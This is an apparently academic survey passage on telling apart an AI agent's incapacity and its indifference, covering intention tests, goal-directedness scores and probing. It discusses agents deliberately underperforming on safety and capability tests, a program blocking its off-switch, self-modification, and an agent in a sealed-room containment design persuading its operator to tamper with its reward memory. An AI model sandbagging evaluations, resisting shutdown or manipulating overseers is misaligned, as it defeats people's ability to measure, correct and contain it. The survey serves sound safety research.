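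Kenton and colleagues use this idea to question a proposal in *Agent Incentives* about a program that chooses posts to show a user. Under the proposal, the program is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Designers usually build such a model from records of past clicks. If users reacted differently to the posts, those records would differ, and so would the model and the program's choices. By the adaptation test, the program is influencing users' opinions in a goal-directed way, although the original diagram doesn't show this. The conclusion doesn't apply if the designers get their predictions in a way that doesn't depend on how users' opinions change.

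### What an action was for

To test whether an agent intends an effect of its action, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, ask whether it would still choose that action if the effect were guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants but would stop if they were certain to grow without water, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were doomed in any case, so he didn't intend to destroy it. He wouldn't light it if the insurer were going to pay him regardless, so he did intend to get the payout.

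Leaving out some details about chance, an agent that follows policy $\pi$ intends its effect on a set of variables $Y$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

and no smaller set of variables would do. The right side is the utility of the alternative when $Y$ keeps the values it has under $\pi$. The concerned robot, once it knows the facts, takes route B for a utility of 9. If the shelf stayed whole on route A as well, A would be worth 10, so the robot takes B in order to protect the shelf. The indifferent robot on route A gets 10. Route B with a broken shelf would still give it only 9, so it doesn't intend to break anything.

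This calculation requires knowing the agent's utility function. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which the experimenter guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every such intervention and leaves the alternative policy only for a strictly better one. They also prove that intending an outcome requires the same path in the diagram as an instrumental control incentive.

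The test is good at showing why an agent does something, but less good at showing why it doesn't. If the staff bolted the shelf to the wall, the indifferent robot, the ignorant one and the one with an excluded channel would all stay on route A. The test is more useful after an ability has been restored. If a robot learns about the shelf and moves to route B, bolting the shelf shows whether it moved for the shelf's sake, because if it did, it will go back to A.

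Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One group had trained with the coin always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one of these agents, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been running to reach the coin. Agents trained with the coin in many places did change course for it.

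They also tried the test on the language model GPT-4, after telling it to get a user to say "banana". It gave hints about a yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and carried on when the user mentioned an apple instead.

### Effects on later episodes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning algorithms exploit their influence on their own future data. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner behaves that way. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or bad luck, so Krueger et al. built environments simple enough that they could be confident a learner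 would pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In one environment, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero. The best prediction for both is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict at the next step. In the other environment, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
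|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward in the present round by 0.5 but lowers it in the next by 1. A learner that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so that only the present reward counted. They treated frequent cooperation as a failure.

Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though the measure of performance hadn't changed. This is probably because learners that have been cooperating are doing better when they are compared, so they get copied.

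This result doesn't show whether the single learner ignored the next round because it lacked an ability or because it didn't care. That learner gave no weight to the next round's reward. The outer process ranked learners by a reward that their earlier moves had helped to produce, so it added both a longer view and a stake in the later result. The change therefore can't be attributed to restoring a missing ability alone.

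Q-learning with no population kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, even though it put no weight on later rewards. It usually repeats its last move, so it mostly received 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting, and its estimates for the two moves stayed close together. An observer who saw only its moves might have concluded that it cared about its future.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its cooperation. In the simple tests, this reduced failures nearly to the level of ordinary learners, though small populations with very frequent comparisons still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made users' interests drift further.

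Researchers have since tried to make training short-sighted on purpose. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that drops later rewards from what the agent maximises. To keep the agent useful, the method relies on an overseer who considers later effects when deciding whether to approve each action. Such an agent may act as if it were planning ahead, because the overseer approves of actions expected to help later.

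### Myopia and effort in language models

Some tests of myopia in language models examine only the text of their answers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a set of questions that offer a choice between a smaller immediate reward and a larger delayed one. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a grader to score answers from 1 (a long-term view) to 4 (complete disregard of later consequences). These scores describe the advice or opinions in an answer, but a model could praise saving for old age in every reply and still choose each word without regard to what follows it.

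A more direct test would be to ask a model to choose at random between two replies whose first words are equally neutral, one of which ends with an insult. In half the trials the model gives only the first word, and in the other half it gives the whole reply. If the model avoids the insulting reply mainly when it has to give the whole reply, the later words seem to influence its choice of the first. But a model that only predicts the next word might do the same. If its instructions describe a polite speaker, it can predict that such a speaker wouldn't begin that reply. The result would therefore fit both explanations, as in the problem of the many planners.

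Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from effort by measuring ability first. They define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{r - r_0}{r_{\max} - r_0}$$

Here $r$ is the model's average result, $r_0$ is the average result of random choices, and $r_{\max}$ is the best average result that any policy could get with no more ability than the model has. Suppose random choices build a tower 15 centimetres high on average, and the model's abilities should allow 18. If the model builds 17, it scores $2/3$. A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it is clumsy.

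The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement was noisy. To find out how accurately it could measure, the researchers also had it estimate a single block's height as a separate task. They then simulated the towers it would have built with that accuracy.

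Most models performed below their own ability. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and the length of the text didn't explain the drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. The ranking of the models was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

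The researchers also tried to make the result matter more through prompts. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model still performed well below what its measuring ability allowed.

A low score is evidence against incapacity if the model understood how the parts of the task fitted together, but it doesn't prove that the model didn't care how tall the tower was. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, so a model could care about the tower but care more about finishing.

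Arghal and colleagues changed whether an object was useful and looked for a change in behaviour. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes shown as text. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model picked up the key in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. So the model pursued the key mostly, but not only, as a means of reaching the goal. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal and the key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs, whereas an agent with no interest in keys and no habit of turning one way would have collected it in about half.

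### How the tests can mislead

Training that gives an agent an ability may also make it care about the outcome. Suppose the staff teach the indifferent robot about shelves by showing it recordings of broken ones, and mark it down whenever it chooses a route that leads to a broken shelf. If it later avoids route A, it may have learnt to dislike broken shelves during the lessons. The staff could check this by teaching another copy the same facts without marking its choices.

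Even a single sentence can have this double effect. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it changed course once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations for the refusal, both of which would produce the same replies. Perhaps GPT-4 hadn't connected the French text with explosives until the user named them, so the sentence gave it new information. Or perhaps it knew all along, and the sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless.

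An agent may also underperform on purpose. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong goals could behave well, or fail a safety test, when that served its goals. A robot that wanted to protect shelves, and expected the staff to remove this goal if they noticed it, would have a reason to keep breaking shelves during tests. Measuring ability separately doesn't solve this, because the agent can hold back there too. If the model that built a 17-centimetre tower had also measured so carelessly in the separate test that the researchers put its limit at 17 centimetres, its score would have risen from $2/3$ to 1.

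Finally, no finite set of trials can prove indifference. If the assumptions hold, a single change of choice can reveal that an agent cares about the variable, but seeing no change only limits how often it is likely to respond. If an agent ignores the variable in 300 independent trials, an experimenter can be 95 per cent confident that it would respond in fewer than 1 per cent of similar trials. She can't extend this result to situations unlike the ones she tested. For example, a robot might start to care about shelves only when fewer than ten were left, and trials in a full warehouse would never reveal this.

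## Telling the two apart from the inside

An engineer who can read a robot's software can check whether the robot represents the shelf and its own effect on the shelf, and then whether altering that representation changes the robot's decision. She can do this without waiting for the robot to choose differently.

Suppose three robots know that route A breaks the shelf. One cares about the shelf and one doesn't. The third cares, but its decision rule assumes that its choice of route doesn't affect the shelf, and that the shelf will be intact unless the robot is told otherwise. An engineer first overwrites each robot's prediction with one in which the shelf survives on both routes, then with one in which it breaks on both.

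| Robot | Its values for A and B, unaltered | Shelf survives on both | Shelf breaks on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 5 and 9, takes B | 10 and 9, takes A | 5 and 4, takes A |
| Indifferent | 10 and 9, takes A | 10 and 9, takes A | 10 and 9, takes A |
| Concerned, with an excluded channel | 10 and 9, takes A | 10 and 9, takes A | 5 and 4, takes A |

Only the first robot changes its choice. The other two always take route A, but their internal values differ because the third robot assigns a lower value to any morning that ends with a broken shelf. If a robot had no representation of the shelf, the engineer would have nothing to overwrite.

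A missing representation suggests incapacity. A representation that never affects the robot's choice suggests indifference or an excluded channel, and one that affects how the robot values outcomes suggests concern. Each inference can fail, partly because neural networks don't store information in neatly separate places. They spread it over thousands of numbers called activations, which they compute again for each input.

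### Finding a representation

To find out whether a network represents something, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict it from the network's activations. To test whether the robot represents the shelf's condition, staff would record its activations on many mornings, label each recording by whether the shelf was intact, train the probe on most of the recordings and test it on the rest. To test whether the robot represents its own effect on the shelf, they would need a second probe that predicts whether the route under consideration would break it.

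A probe can succeed because of what it has learnt itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels, which a probe could learn only by memorising the label for each word.

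| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was hardly any better at grammar but much better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that this comparison is also flawed, because the random task is unlike real language. The task always gives a word such as "love" the same label, but in English "love" can be a noun or a verb.

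Another difficulty is that a network's input may already contain the answer. A photograph of the aisle shows whether the shelf is broken, so a powerful probe could recover this from activations that do little more than copy the photograph. *Before the Choice* (2026) observes that the complete input of a deterministic model constrains all its later activations. The question is therefore how the model organises and uses this information, not whether its activations contain anything new.

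Probes can still help distinguish ignorance from indifference. Arghal and colleagues, who had a language model navigate mazes to reach a goal, also trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze. The model may have been trying to reach the goal with a mistaken picture of the maze, much as the concerned robot broke shelves because of a false belief.

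This evidence is suggestive but not strong. With only four possible moves, some wrong ones would match the reconstruction by chance, and the model's moves overall fitted the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed one. When the researchers altered activations in a single layer at the places where they had read the map, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the model's answer.

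### Finding out whether the network uses it

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, uses a given piece of information by removing it. They trained a linear probe to detect a grammatical property in BERT's activations, deleted the part of the activations that the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted an equal number of randomly chosen directions from the activations.

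| Property | Probe's accuracy before removal | BERT's accuracy before removal | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe detected the start of a phrase far better than guessing, which would have scored 59 per cent, but BERT predicted words just as well without this information. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not indicate how much BERT's word predictions depended on that property.

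Phrases may still make a difference to BERT. Elazar and colleagues removed the information about them near the end of the network, and suggest that BERT may have used it earlier. In the tests reported in the table, BERT could also see the word it was predicting. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase information lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, while random removal lowered it to 57.5.

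*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap inside a single probe, which detects whether a statement is true. The researchers split the probe's signal into many small components. They then told the language model Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and deleted some of these components as it answered. Deleting components that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer reversed between 13 and 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting components that mattered mainly to the probe reversed 6 per cent, and deleting random ones reversed 1 per cent. The difference was smaller, at 12 against 8.5 per cent, when the researchers chose components using half the statements and tested them on the other half.

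A network may also fail to use information that would help it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on trials where a model gave the wrong answer, a linear probe on the last layer could recover the right one 73.9 per cent of the time. The model had the information but didn't get it into its answer, which is closer to incapacity than to indifference.

### Swapping Spanish for French

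In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic show that a network can use the same information in more than one form. For each word in a language model's vocabulary, they found the direction in the model's activations that, on average, makes it more likely to say that word, now or later. They could then read which words were active as the model worked and swap one for another.

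They gave the model a passage in Spanish that never named its language, and asked four kinds of question. The word "Spanish" was active about equally often in all four. The researchers then swapped it for "French":

| Task | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | The answer changes from Spanish to French |
| Name a famous author in that language | The answer changes from García Márquez to Hugo |
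| Continue the passage | None: the model continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | None: the model still notices an inserted French sentence |

The results were similar across eight passages. The swap changed the form of the language information that the model uses to talk and reason about Spanish, but not whatever it uses to write Spanish. The model could hardly have continued in Spanish without using information about the language, but someone who had tried only the last two tasks might have concluded that it represents the language and does not use it.

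An intervention that has no effect therefore shows only that the network didn't need that representation for that task. To conclude from this that a robot is indifferent to the shelf, an engineer would have to find and alter every representation of the shelf that could affect the choice.

An intervention that has an effect doesn't prove that the agent cares either. BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, but it has no evident stake in whether a word is a noun. Likewise, an indifferent robot might use the shelf as a landmark and take a wrong turn if the engineer erased its representation of the shelf. She should instead alter the robot's prediction of the shelf's future condition, leave its representation of the present unchanged, and see whether its values for the routes change. Even if they do, the robot may want the shelf intact only because debris would slow it down.

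### When the probe finds nothing

When a probe does no better than chance, the model may still be using the information, because a different probe might find it. Elazar and colleagues assume that the model can't be using it. In 11-by-11 mazes, Arghal and colleagues' linear probe identified 39.1 per cent of squares correctly, while a probe with a hidden layer identified 75.7 per cent. A more flexible probe is less likely to miss a representation but, as Hewitt and Liang found, more likely to work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model.

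Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in one network, which they had trained to count black shapes in pictures. They copied activations from a picture with two shapes into the network as it processed a picture with one. Copying the middle-layer activations for just one shape changed the answer from one to two, although a linear probe could recover the count only weakly from such activations. In the last layers, probes recovered the count from the shapes' activations with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying those activations did not change the answer.

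Even if the representation is missing, the cause may be indifference. Suppose staff train a new robot from scratch and reward it only for parcels. If the shelf has no bearing on parcels, training does not push the network to track it, and the robot may never learn that route A breaks the shelf. A probe would find no representation of the damage, just as it would find none in a robot that cares about the shelf but has never seen a broken one. The new robot is also indifferent, and it is ignorant because its training gave the shelf no weight.

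The Anthropic researchers offer partial evidence that need shapes what a model represents. They showed the model text with lines of similar length and asked it to continue the text, state how many characters a line had, or give the first letter of that number. When the model merely continued the text, numbers were almost never active in the form that the researchers could read. They became active when it had to state the count, and more so when it had to work out the first letter. In one case, the researchers replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, and the stated count changed from 46 to 65 and the letter from F to S. But the model broke its lines in the right place even when no number was active in that form, so it must have been tracking the length in some other way, and the task changed only how it represented the count.

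An agent may also represent things it doesn't need. Elazar and colleagues cite work by Ravichander and others, who found that models encode grammatical properties even when their task doesn't require them. Missing representations are probably more common in narrow systems, since there is a theorem that sufficiently general agents must have learnt a model of their world.

Staff could look for the cause by training another copy of the robot on the same recordings, but with a reward for intact shelves. If this copy learns to represent the shelf, the original had the data and capacity to do so, and its own reward probably gave it no reason to. If the copy also fails, the cause is more likely to be poor data or too small a network. This comparison gives evidence about the training reward, which may differ from what the trained robot values. To test the robot itself, staff would have to teach it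 about the shelf without rewarding any choice, and then alter what it had learnt.

### Whether there is a goal to find

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no test of either kind can measure an agent's goals objectively. They criticise a behavioural measure that rates how strongly an agent pursues a goal by how well that goal predicts its actions. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so the measure gives zero whatever the mouse does. They point out that this doesn't show that the mouse doesn't want cheese. The measure misses latent concern for the same reason.

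They also argue that goals have no definite boundaries. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and one can always divide the possibilities further.

In their view, looking inside the mouse wouldn't settle this. Different systems, or different parts of the same system, may pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend on facts outside the agent. A mouse could learn to find cheese while representing it only as something yellow, and a probe for "cheese" might then miss the goal.

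To support the point about mechanisms, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a probe to tell from a network's weights (its fixed internal numbers) which task it had learnt. The probe did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the methods described above, because they read activations while a network is working. They also compare one network with an altered version of itself, so they don't require different networks to store a goal in the same way.

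*The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to the broader worry by arguing that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit, because it states which candidate objectives it considers. Staff who want to know whether a robot values parcels alone, or parcels and shelves, can design an experiment in which those two candidates predict different behavior. The result won't rule out every other candidate. A robot that avoids route A might dislike only the noise of a shelf breaking, and the staff would need another experiment to find out.

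*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a similar view of beliefs. There may be limits to how precisely one can specify what a system believes, but this doesn't make its beliefs meaningless. The paper adds that language models are harder to interpret than animals. An observer can usually guess that a dog wants food and infer from its behaviour where it thinks the food is, but with a language model both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain.

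Rajcic and Søgaard allow that several interpretations of an agent may be equally valid if each successfully predicts the agent's behaviour. This is compatible with distinguishing incapacity from indifference, because the two interpretations predict different behaviour once the robot learns about the shelf.

They accept that measures of goals can be useful in practice, as long as researchers state their assumptions, but they propose watching how agents behave in realistic simulations without trying to identify a goal. A simulated warehouse would help with the robot only if it gave the robot knowledge or abilities it lacked in the real one.

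## Why incapacity is expected to end as ability grows

A robot that has left its off-switch alone for a year may behave differently after an upgrade. The usual reason for expecting incapacity to end and indifference to last is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. As an agent's ability grows, it gains means of affecting the world, concepts for representing it and foresight about the effects of its actions.
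2. Growth in ability does not by itself change what the agent's objective depends on.
3. An agent acts on whatever it cares about and can affect.
4. Therefore, an agent that leaves a variable alone only through incapacity, and has a latent concern for it, will stop leaving it alone as its ability grows. An agent that leaves it alone out of indifference will go on doing so.

The end of incapacity can be welcome or unwelcome. When the concerned robot learnt which route broke the shelf, it began to avoid breaking it, but the yearly program's better model gave it a reason to block its off-switch. One objection to the second premise is that training an agent in a new skill may also change its objective. Even if the second premise is true, the first and third can fail.

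### Planning for more ability than an agent has

Everitt, Filan and colleagues, who studied the chess program that can rewrite its own goal, thought it would be hard to keep highly intelligent agents from finding out how to modify themselves. They considered it "the more robust solution" to build agents that don't want to. A designer who relied on an agent's ignorance would have to block every way it could modify itself. For example, a humanoid robot could plug itself into a computer terminal and patch its code, and a Mars rover could change its future behaviour by running into a rock that damages its computer.

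Their model lets an agent make any modification at any step, which exaggerates what a real agent could do. An optimal realistic agent keeps its original aims even with this freedom, so they conclude that one with fewer opportunities would too. A proof that an agent can't find the bug in its text interface would not extend to a cleverer agent in the same way. They assume, but do not test, that cleverer agents are more likely to find such bugs.

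In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) calls a system robust to scaling up if its safety doesn't depend on its not being too powerful. To check this, he suggests imagining what would happen if the system fully maximised whatever it optimises. In one of his examples, designers give an AI system an incentive to do one thing, then add restrictions so that the best way of doing it has a side effect they like. A more capable version finds a way around the restrictions. He expected more capable versions to arrive because he thought AI was still near the start of an S-shaped curve, where large gains can come quickly. He also acknowledged that people may have to rely on systems without this robustness and be careful not to push them too far.

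Yudkowsky's omnipotence test imagines a system with unlimited knowledge and power. Such a system has no incapacity, so only its objective and decision rule can restrain it. He chose this extreme case partly because nobody can be very confident about the limits of an advanced system's power. He also considers it a bug if a system searches for a way past a security measure, even if its designers expect the search to fail. He would still consider putting the computer in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, but only as a second line of defence. A system could pass the test without using unlimited power well, for instance by pausing whenever it gains an ability that its programmers haven't approved.

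Passing the test doesn't make a system safe at its present level of ability. The concerned robot would pass the test for shelves, since with full knowledge and power it would keep them whole, but it breaks one every morning until it learns the truth. It lacks what Garrabrant calls robustness to scaling down. His example is a system that takes only actions it predicts people would approve of. With perfect predictions it does what they want, but a weaker version predicts badly, its errors multiply, and it may end up pursuing what looks like a random goal.

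### What it takes to achieve many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which can achieve enough multi-step goals must have learnt a model of its environment, whether or not anyone built one into it. This supports the view that a more able agent must also know more. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a reason to doubt that view when he proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without representing the world explicitly.

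The proof applies to an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what follows each action never change. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal of depth $n$ is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the highest that any policy could reach.

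Let $P$ be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. By Theorem 1, if $n$ is greater than 1, one can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ from the agent's choices alone, and its error is limited by

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a warehouse door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. An examiner gives a robot the goal of pressing a red or blue button and then pushing the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it presses red and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it presses blue and the door opens more than $k$ times. It can't control how often the door opens, so it should bet on the more likely result. When $k$ is 2, blue succeeds with probability 0.62. When $k$ is 3, red succeeds with probability 0.65. If the robot always bets correctly, it switches from blue to red when $k$ reaches 3, and the examiner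 can infer that the door opens on between about 26 and 36 per cent of pushes. The examiner can repeat this for every action and state, and use more pushes for greater precision.

The table gives the limit on the error for an event with a probability of one half. (A limit above 0.5 rules nothing out.)

| Depth of goals | Agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best policy | Agent succeeds at least 10% as often |
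|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it can handle very long goals, but it may know little about rare events. If an event happens once in 1,000 times, the limit on the model's error for an agent in the first column with goals of depth 101 is about 0.005. That is five times the event's probability, so the agent could act as if the event never happened.

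According to Theorem 2, agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need a model. A robot trying to open the door on its next move needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not whether the chance is 90 per cent or 9 per cent. If every action had the same chance, any choice would be optimal, so an examiner couldn't learn anything about that chance from what the robot chose. A short-sighted agent can therefore become perfect at its task without learning much that would help it affect anything else.

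Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the examiner's method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learnt to handle longer goals. The researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment is evidence that the method can recover a model, but not that agents acquire a model without being built to learn one.

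The theorem supports only part of the first premise. Richens and colleagues derive that the agent has knowledge, but they assume that it can get from any state to any other, which already grants it the means to affect everything. They also point out that they prove only that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Because the goals come from outside, the theorem concerns what an agent can do when asked, not what it would do for its own reasons. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of the conditions, including full observation, and covers less general agents.

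### Growth in another direction

An agent can become more able without gaining the ability it lacks. To find out whether a robot knows that route A breaks the shelf, the examiner has to give it goals that involve the shelf. A robot that improves only at goals about parcels need not learn anything about shelves, unless broken shelves affect the parcels.

An agent can also achieve every goal and still not know what causes what. Suppose a forklift passes and a shelf shakes within the same time step. Richens and colleagues show that an agent could plan perfectly from the probability of each combination of these events after each action, without knowing whether the forklift shakes the shelf or the shaking moves the forklift. It would need to know this if someone changed how the environment worked, for example by bolting down the shelf.

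Designers of general agents accept such gaps. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a world model should capture the properties that matter for its purpose, not every aspect of the environment. A language model may also improve unevenly as it grows. Researchers trained 255 models for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), which describes how to measure whether the performance gap between two settings narrows, persists or widens with more computing power.

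Uneven growth can also end restraint early. Garrabrant describes a system in which one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the first part grows faster, it may find plans that exploit the second part's weaknesses. A commenter replied that there is no general reason to expect such a gap, especially when designers train both parts the same way.

There is some reason to expect an agent's growing abilities to extend to the variables for which it has a latent concern. The yearly program sorts fewer parcels when the power is off, so a version that tracks the switch will predict its yearly total better than one that doesn't. If designers keep the version that predicts best, they will tend to choose one that tracks the switch. The single-parcel program would gain nothing from tracking the switch, so this selection wouldn't favour doing so. The pressure depends on the training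 data, because neither program could learn about the switch if nobody used it during training.

Some incapacities will never end. A robot that cares about shelves can't save the one it broke last week, however capable it becomes, and more data would never let AIXI represent itself.

### A sealed room

Designers can also try to make an incapacity last. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent, BoMAI, that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator enters replies and rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.

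Cohen and colleagues think that a nation or a large company could afford to build a room that seals a computer's operator off from the outside world. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded, in order, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, a second concrete box and a Faraday cage. He types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either near-vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. The design assumes that information can travel only by matter waves, packets of matter, light or gravitational waves. They also consider whether the operator could send signals by blocking neutrinos, but a person blocks only about one every few years.

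The room keeps the agent indifferent to the outside world by ensuring that nothing the operator does after leaving can change the rewards of the episode that has just ended. The agent can still affect the outside world by persuading the operator to do something there. In a causal influence diagram, a path runs from the agent's decision to the outside world, but none runs from there to the rewards that count. If the agent cared about its rewards in all episodes, it could gain even in the same room by persuading the operator to help it later. Because the room keeps the agent indifferent, Cohen and colleagues can argue that it would go on with its task even if it became omniscient.

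For the design to work, the agent must also believe that outside events can't affect its reward. Cohen and colleagues point out that two models could fit its experience equally well, one in which the reward is the number the operator enters and another in which it is the number stored in the computer's memory. An agent that believed the second might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would tamper with the memory.

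The proposed solution penalises models for the memory they need during an episode. A model that needs $\ell$ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is one half, ten extra cells reduce the starting weight by a factor of about 1,000. The room can be in only a limited number of states, and a model that also tracks the outside world during the episode should need more cells.

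By Theorem 5, as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will eventually use only models in which its reward doesn't depend on outside events caused by its actions in that episode. This assumes that one of the agent's models is exactly right, and that any sufficiently accurate model in which the reward does depend on such events needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence for the second assumption, from agents for ten simulated control tasks. Agents for larger environments mostly used wider neural networks, but the widths for two environments of the same size were 400 and 1,600.

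BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world many times over, so nobody could run it. The theorem also applies only in the limit. Cohen and colleagues offer an informal argument for safety before then, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which restates their result, still doesn't prove it for that period. They expect the agent to learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Safety during this period would depend on the agent learning these things in that order.

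### A region the agent never models

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, considers designing an AI system so that it doesn't model some part of physical or mathematical reality, or models it only crudely. For example, designers might not want a system to model human minds in detail, in case it used that knowledge to manipulate its programmers. He wrote that nobody had investigated how to build in such a limit so that the system would try to preserve it.

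Keeping a capable system ignorant of one thing would be difficult because facts are connected. A system that has to predict everything about a house except what is in the basement must still predict the electricity bill and what the owner carries upstairs. To predict these well, it might construct something that isn't technically a model of the basement but serves the same purpose. Yudkowsky also imagines an excellent mathematician who never knows whether 333 is a prime number. She would have to avoid adding up its digits, because their sum, 9, shows that 333 is divisible by 9. If asked to multiply 3 by 100 + 10 + 1, she would also have to avoid noticing that 333 is a multiple of 3.

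In practice, a weaker exclusion might be enough. According to the entry on *epistemic exclusion*, designers would have some practical purpose in mind, which might not require both perfect predictions about everything else and complete ignorance of the excluded part. If they wanted to prevent manipulation, a system with a very rough idea of how people think might be acceptable.

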